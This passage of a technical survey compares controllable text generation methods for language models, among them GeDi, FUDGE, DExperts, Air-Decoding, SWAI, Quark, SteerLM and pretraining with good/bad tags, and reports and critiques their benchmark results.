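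GeDi's main test used the openings of 50 book chapters. GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) continued each one, steered by a 345-million-parameter guide trained on film reviews. Crowdworkers rated the results from 1 to 5 for positivity and for how much they read like a book, with two ratings per text. Every method used greedy decoding with CTRL's repetition penalty, a setup that suited CTRL. Three of CTRL's developers also worked on GeDi.

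| Method | Positivity, positive request | Positivity, negative request | Book-likeness, positive request | Book-likeness, negative request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL without control | 3.18 | 3.18 | 4.18 | 4.18 |
| CTRL | 2.86 | 2.90 | 3.81 | 3.64 |
| PPLM | 3.53 | 2.62 | 4.14 | 3.96 |
| GeDi's guide writing alone | 3.36 | 2.15 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| GeDi | 3.65 | 1.98 | 4.19 | 4.02 |

CTRL's five-star and one-star codes made almost no difference to the tone of its texts, about 30% of which resembled Amazon reviews. GeDi did much better than PPLM on negative requests, but the gap of 0.12 on positive ones is too small to mean much with 50 prompts.

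When the guide used control codes to write text itself, raters thought that more than 60% of its output resembled film reviews. When it used them only to score GPT-2's candidates, that share fell to 2% for positive requests and 7% for negative ones, and the control of tone became stronger.

GeDi was also fast. It took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for GPT-2 XL alone and 3.116 for PPLM.

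To control topic, the developers trained a guide on news articles, each with a topic name in front and a code of "true" or "false" marking whether the name matched the article. The training data covered only four topics, but the guide could also steer short, neutral prompts towards new ones such as "space", "education" and "climate". It did less well with longer prompts. CTRL did poorly with codes that were missing from its training data, even though it had learned many more topics.

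### FUDGE: predicting the finished text

A word can make an attribute more likely before the text shows it. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) therefore trained a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text would have the attribute. They cut each training text off after every token and gave each fragment the label of the complete text, so a formal sentence of ten tokens provides ten training examples, the first of which is a single token labelled "formal".

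During generation, FUDGE takes the 200 most likely next tokens, adds each one to the text in turn, and multiplies its probability by the classifier's prediction:

p(next token | text, a) ∝ p(next token | text) · P(finished text has a | text and next token)

This is the Bayes formula for a single token, with a classifier trained to estimate exactly the quantity the formula requires. The classifier is a small LSTM, so running it on 200 candidates takes little compute.

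For topics, Yang and Klein used the word lists from the PPLM study. Their classifier predicted whether a given word would appear later in the text, and FUDGE added this score to each candidate's logit:

(λ / N) · Σⱼ log P(word j appears later | text and next token)

N is the number of words on the list. With λ = 4, the score roughly corresponds to requiring four words from the list to appear. In one text about space, FUDGE generated the phrase "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Ship" was not on the list, but it made "Earth", a listed word, more likely to follow.

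The comparison repeated PPLM's topic test. All methods steered the same medium-sized GPT-2 and sampled from the ten most likely tokens, but PPLM ran without its ranking step. Simple weighted decoding added a fixed bonus, tuned by Yang and Klein, to the logit of every listed word. Three crowdworkers judged each pair of texts.

| Method compared with FUDGE | On topic, method | On topic, FUDGE | Fluency, method | Fluency, FUDGE |
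|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without control | 16% | 78% | 4.11 | 4.30 |
| Fine-tuning with labels | 24% | 76% | 3.95 | 4.22 |
| Simple weighted decoding | 49% | 75% | 2.50 | 4.21 |
| PPLM | 45% | 74% | 4.05 | 4.16 |

This comparison is a cleaner test of whether editing activations helps than the original PPLM study, because PPLM and simple weighted decoding used the same word lists and sampling rule, and neither method ranked its texts. Their texts were about equally relevant, but those from weighted decoding were much less fluent because they often repeated words from the list. Editing the activations was therefore a better way to use a word list than adding a bonus to the listed words.

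FUDGE also changes only output probabilities, yet its text was far more relevant than PPLM's and slightly more fluent. A better attribute model thus achieved more than PPLM without changing activations, so PPLM's advantage over simple weighted decoding did not depend on changing them. Yang and Klein had to train FUDGE's attribute model on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2, whereas PPLM needed only the list.

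Fine-tuning with labels was a form of conditional training on the same data, where the label was a word that would appear later in the text. During generation, Yang and Klein ran the model once for each word on the list and averaged the predictions, which they call an ad hoc solution. The 24% result is weak evidence of how well a model trained on topic labels would have done, and they did not run CTRL.

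The FUDGE paper also tested a stricter attribute by asking for the second line of a rhyming couplet. The line had to rhyme with the first, follow the metre and end a sentence. FUDGE succeeded in 44% of 154 attempts, fine-tuning with labels in 21%, and PPLM in none. PPLM's small classifiers could hardly detect metre or rhyme from GPT-2's last layer, while FUDGE's worked directly on the text. The automatic checker used narrow rules and passed only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines.

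### DExperts: an expert and an anti-expert

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steered with two fine-tuned language models. The expert learned from text with the attribute, and the anti-expert from text with the opposite attribute. At each step, all three models process the same text, and the method combines their logits:

logits = z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z comes from the main model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert, and α is the control strength. The formula multiplies each token's original probability by (p⁺/p⁻)^α. If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the anti-expert gives it 0.01, α = 2 makes that token four times as likely relative to a token on which they agree.

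DExperts and GeDi both compare two opposing models, but GeDi converts the comparison into an attribute probability, which can't exceed 1, while DExperts uses a score without that limit. Under GeDi, two clearly positive words therefore receive almost the same score even if one is much more positive.

To protect fluency, Liu and colleagues first limited the main model's candidates to the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reached 0.9, a rule called nucleus sampling. The guides then changed the probabilities only within that set, so they could not introduce a word to which the main model gave a very low probability.

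For sentiment, they trained each guide on about 4,000 sentences from film reviews and used it to steer GPT-2 Large. The test had 5,000 neutral prompts, plus 2,500 that GPT-2 always continued negatively and 2,500 that it nearly always continued positively. Each method wrote 25 continuations per prompt, except that PPLM was so slow that it received only a tenth of the prompts. CTRL used its review code with a rating of 5.0 or 1.0. These are the results when the target was positive text:

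| Method | Positive texts, neutral prompts | Positive texts, negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large without control | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.28 |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.11 |
| CTRL | 61.8% | 18.9% | 43.79 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.41 |
| Positive expert alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.32 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.83 |

DExperts had by far the best control, at a perplexity close to CTRL's. The positive expert used alone did better than DExperts on negative prompts, but it tended to steer every text towards films. Liu and colleagues conclude that what CTRL learned from Amazon reviews did not transfer to other kinds of text.

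Parts of this comparison favoured DExperts. The sentiment classifier that graded the texts was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the two guides. CTRL used nucleus sampling instead of its recommended near-greedy decoding, and Khalifa and colleagues had found that CTRL's sentiment scores depend heavily on such settings. PPLM's average perplexity was high because occasional texts had extreme perplexities.

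Human raters ranked the methods similarly. For negative continuations of positive prompts, they preferred the sentiment of DExperts' text in 62% to 78% of comparisons with uncontrolled GPT-2, CTRL, PPLM and a GPT-2 trained further on negative web text. GeDi came close to DExperts on sentiment, but its texts were much less fluent and strayed further from the prompt.

Liu and colleagues also tested toxicity reduction on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of them, PPLM for 51.8%, GeDi for 21.7% and DExperts for 12.8%. GeDi's perplexity was 60.03 and DExperts' was 32.41. Guides based on the smallest GPT-2 controlled toxicity as effectively as large ones. DExperts matched GeDi even with about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training.

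Because DExperts needs only output probabilities, it also worked on a version of GPT-3 that Liu and colleagues could access only through OpenAI's API. The API returned only the 100 most likely tokens, but DExperts still reduced average worst-case toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293.

### Why strong guidance makes text less fluent

In weighted decoding, the main model gives higher scores to words that fit the sentence, and the guide gives higher scores to words that distinguish one kind of text from another. As the control strength rises, the guide's scores determine more of the word choices, including those where the attribute is irrelevant.

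In an example from *Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a positive text begins "The painting". A positive guide gives "good" a probability of 0.10 and "of" 0.03, while a negative guide gives them 0.01 and 0.05. GeDi's formula turns these into attribute scores of 0.909 for "good" and 0.375 for "of".

Suppose the main model gives "of" a probability of 0.20 and "good" only 0.0001, since "The painting good" is ungrammatical. "Of" starts out 2,000 times as likely. At a control strength of 5 it is still about 24 times as likely, but at 9 the guide's modest preference for "good" outweighs the main model's much stronger preference for "of". Each wrong word also becomes part of the text the main model continues from.

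*Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect in PPLM's output, with "The potato" as the prompt and military text as the target. At a low control strength, the text was about a popular vegetable. At a medium strength, it described an "attack" on pests by the Chinese government. At a high strength, it called the potato "one of the world's first war weapons" and then became repetitive. Just before "war weapons", GPT-2's own top candidates for the next word included "vegetables", "crops" and "fruits", and none was military.

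### Guiding only at suitable positions

Gu and colleagues concluded that the damage comes from imposing the attribute at the wrong places. They added a regulator that adjusts the control strength for each token. Its simplest version adds up the probabilities that the main model gives to a list of attribute words, then divides the total by a threshold τ:

strength at this step = λ · (total probability of attribute words / τ)

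The guide has almost no influence when the main model is unlikely to use any attribute word next, and more influence than usual when several such words are already plausible. In the potato example, the regulated text called potatoes "one of the world's first major crops" and introduced the British navy in the next sentence, where military words were already plausible under GPT-2 alone.

Gu and colleagues tested the regulator on PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and FUDGE. The task was to continue "My dog died" and "The food is awful" with positive text. They varied the control strength and fitted a straight line to perplexity against the probability that the text was positive. A steeper slope means that fluency falls more for each gain in positive sentiment.

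| Method | Slope without regulator | Slope with word-list regulator |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 136.68 | 56.84 |
| GeDi | 82.23 | 36.48 |
| DExperts | 64.50 | 29.75 |
| FUDGE | 72.47 | 17.68 |

For PPLM, making the text 10 percentage points more positive raised perplexity by about 14 points without the word-list regulator and by about 6 with it. A trained regulator also helped all four methods, but less than the word list did. Perplexity still rose with positivity in every case, so stronger control still made the text less fluent.

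Without the regulator, PPLM wrote "My dog died when I gave him a wonderful surprise gift!" With it, PPLM wrote mournfully about a dog who had been "wonderful, energetic and loving". The sentiment results come from only two prompts, however. The word-list regulator may also do little for an attribute whose words the main model never gives much probability, because the regulator would then keep the guide switched off.

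### Flattening the attribute scores

Zhong and colleagues call the sudden loss of fluency above a certain strength "attribute collapse". Their method, Air-Decoding, trains a positive and a negative guide by prefix-tuning, which learns a short set of vectors placed before the text and leaves the language model unchanged. It then replaces each guide's probability p with −1/ln p before using GeDi's formula. In their example, the score for "good" falls from 0.909 to 0.667, and the score for "of" rises from 0.375 to 0.46.

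A smaller gap alone can't explain why the method works. Air-Decoding used a control strength of 140 for sentiment, and raising 0.667 and 0.46 to that power still favours "good" by a factor of more than 10²². Zhong and colleagues say they have not established the underlying reason.

One likely reason is that the change affects rare words more than common ones. Suppose the positive guide makes a word ten times as likely as the negative guide does. Under GeDi's formula, the word scores 0.909 however rare it is. After flattening, it scores 0.667 if the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.01, but 0.55 if they are 0.00001 and 0.000001. Both guides are language models, so a word to which both assign a low probability often doesn't fit the sentence.

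The main sentiment test used PPLM's 15 prompts, with 50 positive and 50 negative texts per prompt. All the methods in this table steered GPT-2 medium, and human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | Correct sentiment | Perplexity | Human fluency rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 69.1% | 34.89 | 3.56 |
| GeDi | 94.2% | 169.86 | 2.60 |
| DExperts | 94.7% | 51.99 | 3.02 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.8% | 26.66 | 3.96 |

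In a separate test, Zhong and colleagues ran Air-Decoding with and without flattening at a range of control strengths. Both versions reached high accuracy, but perplexity stayed stable only with flattening. They also compared the 200 most likely tokens in the final distribution with the top 200 from the main model and the top 200 from the attribute scores. At high strength, about 10% of the final 200 tokens were also in both other lists with flattening, compared with 1% without it. Flattening therefore gave the method more words that suited both the sentence and the attribute.

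This repair comes closest of the three to removing the trade-off, but Air-Decoding's texts were less varied than those of DExperts. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the high control strength, which concentrates probability on fewer tokens. Less varied text tends to have lower perplexity, so the stable perplexity somewhat overstates the benefit, and the human fluency ratings are better evidence.

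### Setting the strength by entropy

Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, set the control strength at each step from entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. If nearly all the probability is on one word, entropy is close to zero. ECO calculates one entropy e for the main model's top candidates and another for their attribute scores, and turns each into an exponent:

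exponent = 1 + 1 / (1 + e)

p(next token) ∝ p(next token | text)^(main exponent) · P(a | text and next token)^(λ · attribute exponent)

Each exponent is between 1 and 2, and the distribution with the lower entropy has more influence. When grammar leaves only one reasonable word, the main model's exponent approaches 2, which makes the guide less likely to displace that word. When many words would fit, the exponent falls towards 1 and the guide has more influence. One sentence in the paper describes the opposite rule, but the formula and the rest of the explanation match the rule given here.

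Shin and colleagues found that this fits how a chatbot uses different kinds of words. Average entropy was 3.04 for prepositions and similar words, 4.81 for nouns and 5.00 for adjectives. But the effect on the exponent is small. Putting those averages directly into the formula would give an exponent of 1.25 for a preposition and 1.17 for an adjective.

Shin and colleagues added ECO to FUDGE and to two other methods, Director and DASC, which build the attribute classifier into the language model. The chatbots had to reply with a requested emotion, such as happiness or anger, or a requested type of utterance, such as a question. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted each method's control strength until its replies were as grammatical, by an automatic score, as those of the uncontrolled chatbot. They then compared how often a separate classifier found the requested attribute in the replies.

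With a chatbot of 176 million parameters, ECO raised accuracy on emotion from 77.0% to 81.0% for FUDGE, from 79.9% to 82.8% for Director and from 74.7% to 75.7% for DASC. It added at most 1.5% to generation time. In a small human evaluation of Director, ECO also made replies more accurate and more sensible.

ECO gave higher accuracy at the same grammar score, but it did not remove the trade-off between the two. In all of their experiments, Shin and colleagues still saw grammar decline as they increased the control strength past a certain point.

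The gain may also shrink with better models. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, ECO raised Director's accuracy on emotion from 75.43% to 75.66%, about three more correct replies in a test set of 1,286. The gain with Llama 2 was larger on a second dataset, from 65.7% to 68.5%.

Shin and colleagues also tried telling Llama 2 which emotion to express. This practically tied with Director with ECO on the same model. Prompting produced the requested emotion in slightly more replies (76.28%) but had a slightly lower grammar score (90.10 compared with 90.55). They conclude that decoding methods remain more useful, but for emotion they base this on comparing prompted Llama 2 with the small chatbot.

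### Rewards and amplified labels

A guide can also predict a numerical reward, such as a helpfulness rating. For each candidate token, it estimates the expected reward of the finished text if that token comes next and the main model continues as usual. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a value function, or Q function. FUDGE's classifier is a special case in which the reward is 1 if the finished text has the attribute and 0 otherwise. *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (Peysakhovich and Berman, 2026) describes several other versions. Controlled Decoding and GenARM train a scorer for unfinished text, while ARGS avoids this training by using a scorer made for complete texts. Deng and Raffel's method is also reward-based, and other systems use a probe on the model's activations to choose between whole sentences. A scorer trained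 for one reward needs retraining when the reward changes.

Classifier-free guidance, which comes from image generation, needs no separate guide. It compares one model's predictions with and without a label and exaggerates the difference:

logits = z without label + γ · (z with label − z without label)

Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary conditional generation, and a larger value strengthens the label's effect. This could make the strength of a control code adjustable, which it is not in CTRL. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt as the label. It reports improvements equivalent to doubling a model's number of parameters, and a human evaluation found a 75% preference for an assistant's answers with guidance over those without it. But the method runs the model twice for every token, which offsets much of that gain. *Guidance Contrastive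 Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that large language model systems have not widely adopted it.

Peysakhovich and Berman extended this technique to rewards that the user chooses after training. They trained a small language model to write chemical formulas from labels for 25 molecular properties, often leaving some labels out so that it could work without them. Given a new reward, their program samples property labels and measures how much each one changes the next token's log-probability. It adds up these changes, weighting each by how far the reward for those properties is above or below average. Across 24 rewards, this method achieved gains similar to many steps of reinforcement learning without making the molecules less varied. When the best combination of properties was known, giving the model that label worked better on average, but it did worse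 in four cases because the combination was rare in the training data. The experiment did not involve ordinary prose.

### SWAI: back to word statistics

An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, asked whether weighted decoding needs a trained guide at all. Their method, SWAI, uses only word counts from labelled texts. For each token, it compares the log-odds in texts of the target class with the log-odds in all other texts, then divides the difference by its standard error:

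score(w) = [log-odds(w in target texts) − log-odds(w in other texts)] / standard error

Dividing by the standard error prevents rare words from getting high scores by chance. During generation, SWAI takes the main model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. This makes those 50 about 4.5 times as likely relative to the other 50.

The table covers very common words, unlike a list of topic words. For news articles at an elementary reading level, high-scoring words included "people", "very" and "because". At the advanced level they included "which", "by" and "rather". A high-scoring word is therefore nearly always among the model's top candidates. In the PPLM study, by contrast, a bonus for words such as "asteroid" often had no effect because the model had ranked them too low.

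An and colleagues used SWAI to rewrite news articles at an elementary, intermediate or advanced level, and to rewrite online requests in a polite, neutral or impolite tone. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, judged which level or tone each text had. With Llama 3.1 8B as the main model, the results were:

| Method | Reading level, accuracy | Reading level, perplexity | Politeness, accuracy | Politeness, perplexity |
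|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 11.99 | 56.7% | 18.58 |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 11.88 | 22.1% | 51.97 |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 13.12 | 68.8% | 15.62 |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 8.88 | 77.2% | 25.92 |

Two tests by An and colleagues provide good evidence that the word scores caused the improvement. When they randomly shuffled the scores among the tokens, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 percentage points. When they asked for elementary text but used the scores for advanced text, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%.

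The comparison with prompting is much weaker evidence because the Llama models were base versions, which aren't trained to follow instructions. Guessing among three reading levels would be right about a third of the time, so a score of 37.1% suggests that the request to write at a given level had little effect. An instruction-tuned model would probably do much better. The result shows that SWAI can control a base model that prompting can't, but not that it would work better than simply asking a modern assistant.

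The figures for GeDi and DExperts also need caution. Every accuracy reported for them on these two tasks is a multiple of 1/77, and every accuracy for prompting is a multiple of 1/97. The baselines were therefore probably scored on fewer than 100 texts each, while SWAI's 84.53% is only possible with at least 181. DExperts' full set of reading-level scores is consistent with a test in which every text had the same target level, which would not really test control. A gap of more than 45 points is too large to be sampling error, but the methods may not have been tested on the same task.

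SWAI's result also depends on the size of the bonus. Accuracy on reading level was 64.7% with a bonus of 1.0 and 84.5% with 1.5, then declined at 2.0 and 2.5. The main result uses the best of these settings, and An and colleagues report no similar search for the baselines. On toxicity, SWAI's accuracy was 78.3%, barely ahead of DExperts at 76.9%.

Three human annotators identified the intended level of SWAI's texts 78% of the time for elementary, 63% for intermediate and 73% for advanced. These figures are well above chance but lower than the judge's, and the annotators did not rate any baseline. They judged only the reading level, not whether the text made sense. One elementary text about the Amazon says that rainforests do not exist only in Africa, then adds that there are others "in other parts of Africa".

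## Control codes as labels for quality and meaning (2022 to 2026)

Most of CTRL's control codes named the source of a text, such as Wikipedia or a Reddit forum. Gehman and colleagues used labels to grade text for toxicity in 2020, and researchers developed this approach further from 2022. A program scores each passage for toxicity, helpfulness or some other property, and the score becomes the label. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended this approach by training a model on 844 labels for the meaning of a passage.

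These designs removed several of CTRL's limits. A label no longer has to set a whole genre, and users can ask for more or less of an attribute. But developers still have to label the data and train a model on it. In the 2026 tests, an ordinary model fine-tuned to follow concept prompts could be steered more strongly than the model with 844 labels.

### Reward levels in Quark

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, wanted to remove unwanted behaviour from GPT-2 without making its text worse. Their method needs a reward, which is any program that scores a finished text. For toxicity they used Perspective API. Training repeats three steps:

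1. The model continues a set of prompts, and the reward program scores each continuation.
2. The training program sorts all the continuations collected so far by score and divides them into five groups of equal size, each with its own control code.
3. The model trains on text from all five groups, with the group's code in front. A penalty on KL divergence keeps it close to the original GPT-2.

After the first round, the model generates new continuations using the code for the best group. This adds better text to the collection, so the best code comes to represent a higher standard. Users also give the finished model this code when they want it to generate text.

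Quark produced at least one toxic continuation for 3.5% of the 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the DExperts study, compared with 12.8% for DExperts and 52.0% for GPT-2 Large. Its perplexity was 12.47, close to GPT-2's 11.31. Quark continued neutral prompts with positive sentiment 95.0% of the time and negative prompts 46.6% of the time, compared with 61.8% and 18.9% for CTRL.

The same programs that supplied the rewards also graded these tests, which gave Quark an advantage. The human ratings are better evidence. Raters judged Quark's text more positive in 46% of comparisons and CTRL's in 12%. They judged Quark's text more fluent in 28% and CTRL's in 23%.

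### Scores from 0 to 9 in SteerLM

Developers often turn a language model into an assistant in two stages. They fine-tune it on example answers, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to raise a single score that predicts which answers people prefer. Users can't change that preference afterwards. A game developer who wants a rude character, for example, has to work against it. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, replaced the second stage with control codes:

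1. They trained an attribute model on 48,800 conversations that people had rated. It predicts seven scores from 0 to 9, for quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness.
2. The attribute model labelled another 348,600 conversations that had no such ratings.
3. A language model learned to write each response given the prompt and a line of scores, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".
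4. This model wrote new responses with quality set to 9. The attribute model scored them, and the language model trained again on the responses with the scores they had actually earned.

The fourth step means that a poor response to a request for top quality becomes an example of poor quality.

GPT-4 judged the answers to 80 prompts. The 43-billion-parameter SteerLM earned 104.2% of the total score of OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5, while a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA trained with RLHF earned 94.2%. The systems had different base models and training data, so the codes may not account for the whole gap. Every SteerLM answer used the same setting, with quality and helpfulness at 9 and the other attributes at 0, so the test measured how good the answers were but not whether a higher humour score made them funnier.

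*HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that SteerLM's original training does not explicitly make responses match the requested scores. Its revised method samples several responses and trains the model towards the distribution that Bayes' rule gives from the attribute model's predictions. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM drifted from the starting model and reached a very high perplexity. That version used a different attribute model and different training data, so the result may not apply to the original.

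### Good and bad tags in pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used control codes during this stage in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained small models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters and on 3.32 billion tokens of text, and compared ways to use a score for how acceptable the text was.

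They cut every document into segments, scored each one, and put a "good" or a "bad" tag in front of it:

| Task | Segment | Scorer | When a segment is "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxicity | Sentence | A toxic-comment classifier | Its predicted probability of toxicity is above about 0.06% |
| Avoiding personal information | Sentence | A detector of names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details | It contains any such detail |
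| Following Python's style guide | Line of code | A style checker | It breaks any rule |

CTRL labeled each long sequence with one control code for its source. Korbak and colleagues found that tags worked much better on single segments than on whole documents. If a long article has one insult, tagging by segment marks only the sentence containing it as bad.

The tags are part of the text, so the model learns to predict them too. If a prompt contains an insult, the most likely next tag may well be "bad". To keep the model from generating that tag, the program starts generation with a "good" tag and sets the probability of the "bad" tag to zero at every step. The researchers also left 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the model's predictions of ordinary text.

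They compared standard pretraining with five alternatives:

- Filtering drops the documents with the worst average scores and repeats the others until the model has read the same number of tokens.
- Conditional training keeps all the text and adds the tags.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in bad segments.
- Reward-weighted regression makes segments with higher scores count for more in training.
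- Advantage-weighted regression does the same, but first subtracts the score that the model expected at that point.

Korbak and colleagues then had each model write 4,096 texts and scored them with the same programs that had scored the training data. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, a reduction of more than 90%. To measure the loss of general ability, they calculated how much each model's predictions differed from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Conditional training was the only method that no other method beat on both measures at once in any of the three tasks. Filtering was first or second at avoiding unwanted text, but in the personal information and Python style tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method. The two regression methods did poorly on both measures.

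Conditional training kept most of a standard model's ability. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it did slightly better than standard pretraining. After further training on eight language-understanding tasks, the toxicity model averaged 71.4 and the personal-information model 72.5, against 72.1 for the standard models. But conditional training produced less varied text, and its Python model solved fewer programming problems than the standard model. Filtering was the only method that matched the standard model on these problems, and only when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

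Tags also worked better when used from the start of training than when added late. On personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 with tags only in the second half, and 0.0023 with tags only in the last tenth. The switch itself may explain part of the gap, since models given tags late got worse for the first 100 million tokens after the switch, about a third of the shorter period.

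The toxicity labels of Gehman and colleagues had barely helped, perhaps because nearly all their documents were labeled "non-toxic". Korbak and colleagues labeled a sentence bad if it showed the slightest sign of toxicity, so their "good" tag marked unusually clean text. They also trained from scratch and tagged sentences instead of documents.

### Why learn from bad text at all?

Deleting bad documents also removes any facts, vocabulary and good sentences they contain, though it seems simpler than teaching a model to recognise bad text. It also means the model is trained on the remaining documents more often. Korbak and colleagues add that less varied training data can make a model less robust and strengthen social biases.

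Tags let the model use everything while keeping the two kinds of text apart. Ordinary text is a mixture:

p(x) = p(good) · p(x|good) + p(bad) · p(x|bad)

With conditional training, a model learns p(x|good) and p(x|bad) separately, whereas with standard pretraining it learns only their mixture. Both distributions use the same parameters, so what the model learns about grammar from bad sentences also helps it write good ones. The model then generates text using only p(x|good).

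Lu and colleagues also trained a version of Quark on only the best of the five groups of text. Compared with training on all five, this reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 3.5% to 1.4%, but the writing became less fluent (perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92) and less varied (Distinct-2 fell from 0.79 to 0.43). The researchers suspect that the model overfitted to the small set of best texts.

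The main objection is that the model still learns to write bad text, and anyone who can choose the tag can ask for it. Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the vectors for the unwanted codes before releasing a model, but accept that this would not fully solve the problem. The other parameters would retain what the model learned, and a prompt could still make it produce bad text. Korbak and colleagues found that an automated search for prompts that produce bad text kept making progress over ten rounds, although their tagged models resisted it much better than standard ones.

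How much this matters depends on what makes the text bad. If the problem is rudeness, a model that can be rude but normally isn't may be acceptable. But tagging dangerous instructions as "bad" does not remove them from the model. Castillo and colleagues cite 2026 work by O'Brien and colleagues that filters such knowledge out of pretraining data so that later fine-tuning cannot easily bring it back.

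### Commands in place of fixed codes

Fixed codes let users request only the attributes that the developers chose. In *PCFG-Based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, Zhang, Glass and He (2023) replaced the codes with sentences such as "Please generate an AG news report with a sports topic." They used grammar rules to produce many wordings of each request so that the model would not depend on one phrasing.

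They tested the commands with conditional training and with FUDGE, the weighted decoding method whose classifier predicts whether the finished text will have an attribute. In their version, the classifier predicted whether a text would match the command. Both systems used the smallest GPT-2. The training data were news articles on four topics, and the researchers removed one topic at a time to see whether the systems could write about it on request. The table gives the share of texts on the requested topic:

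| Test | Conditional training | FUDGE |
|---|---|---|
| Topics in the training data | 96.7% | 92.7% |
| Missing topic | 22.2% | 3.8% |
| Missing topic, after adding other news collections | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| The same, with unlabelled articles on the missing topic | 45.5% | 41.6% |

Without any control, 0.9% of texts were on the missing topic, so the commands had some effect on a topic the system had never trained on, though a much weaker one than on familiar topics. Some failures partly matched the request. When asked for world news, for example, the model sometimes wrote about sport but named several countries.

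FUDGE failed mostly because it can only reweight what its main model generates, and that model's fine-tuning data included no articles on the topic. When the researchers added unlabelled articles on the topic (last row), FUDGE nearly caught up in accuracy, but its perplexity was still much higher, at 24.9 compared with 14.6.

Conditional training also handled new combinations of commands better than FUDGE did. Zhang and colleagues left the length out of the commands for every training example on one topic, then asked for that topic and a particular length together. Conditional training met both requests 59.3% of the time, almost as often as after training on the full data (61.2%). FUDGE did far better after training on the full data (91.4%) but fell to 54.8% when the combination was new. Ficler and Goldberg had seen the same strength of conditional training in a much smaller model with fixed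 labels.

### Source metadata and harmfulness tags

Source labels remained useful in pretraining. MeCo, a 2025 method by Gao and colleagues, trains models with metadata about the training documents. Castillo and colleagues report that MeCo makes pretraining more efficient and lets users steer the finished model, including towards less harmful text. They also describe 2025 work by Maini and colleagues, who combined harmfulness tags with filtering, rephrased versions of harmful text, and examples of refusals.

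A simple case shows why a source label can help. Suppose the training data come only from Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without labels has to infer the source f from the text so far:

p(next token | text) = Σ_f p(next token | text, f) · p(f | text)

A few informal sentences in the prompt raise the estimated probability that the text comes from Reddit, and the model then writes like a Reddit user. A model that receives the source f as a label can use p(next token | text, f) directly, without estimating f from the text.

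A prompt can still override a label, as happened in tests of CTRL's "Wikipedia" code on web sentences. One reason is that labels and text nearly always agree in the training data. Few training examples therefore teach the model to follow the label when the text suggests something else, and the label adds little information when the text already makes the source clear.

### 844 labels in a separate channel

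Castillo and colleagues designed their training to give the labels more influence. They also wanted to cover most subjects without choosing a few attributes in advance. They took their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept.

They began with 65,536 features from Google's Gemma 3 4B. Another language model judged which features were clear and consistent, and agreed with the researchers on about 80% of the 150 that they checked themselves. Merging similar features and choosing the groups that best covered the training data left 844 labels, each with a description in words. Training then had five main parts:

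1. The researchers cut each document into segments of 128 Gemma tokens and recorded which labels were active in each.
2. For each segment, the model received up to 48 labels for concepts that were present and up to 48 for concepts that were absent.
3. A separate network, the encoder, read these labels. The part of the model that writes text could use the encoder's output but could not change it.
4. At 15% of the boundaries between segments, the researchers swapped in a continuation from elsewhere in the data.
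5. The model also learned to predict the next segment's labels, so that it could write without a user supplying any.

The swaps make the labels more valuable. When an article about gardening suddenly continues with a passage about tax law, the earlier text is of little help in predicting it, but the labels still are. In information theory, the average uncertainty about a segment Y given its context C is H(Y|C). A model that ignores the labels F cannot reduce its loss below this value. A model that uses them can get down to H(Y|C,F), and the difference

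H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,F) = I(Y; F|C)

is the information that the labels add to the context. Swapping continuations raises H(Y|C), while accurate labels keep H(Y|C,F) low. In a test at the smaller of two model sizes, training with swaps made steering 12.2% stronger at the highest setting, with no loss of fluency.

After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model on conversations, including about 361,000 in which the answer expressed an unrelated concept without naming it. Users can steer the finished model towards a new concept in two ways. They can supply 144 example texts, half with the concept and half without, and the program calculates which labels differ between the two halves. Or they can describe the concept in a sentence, which a small trained network converts into labels. Users can adjust the strength of control with either method.

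### Steering strength and text quality

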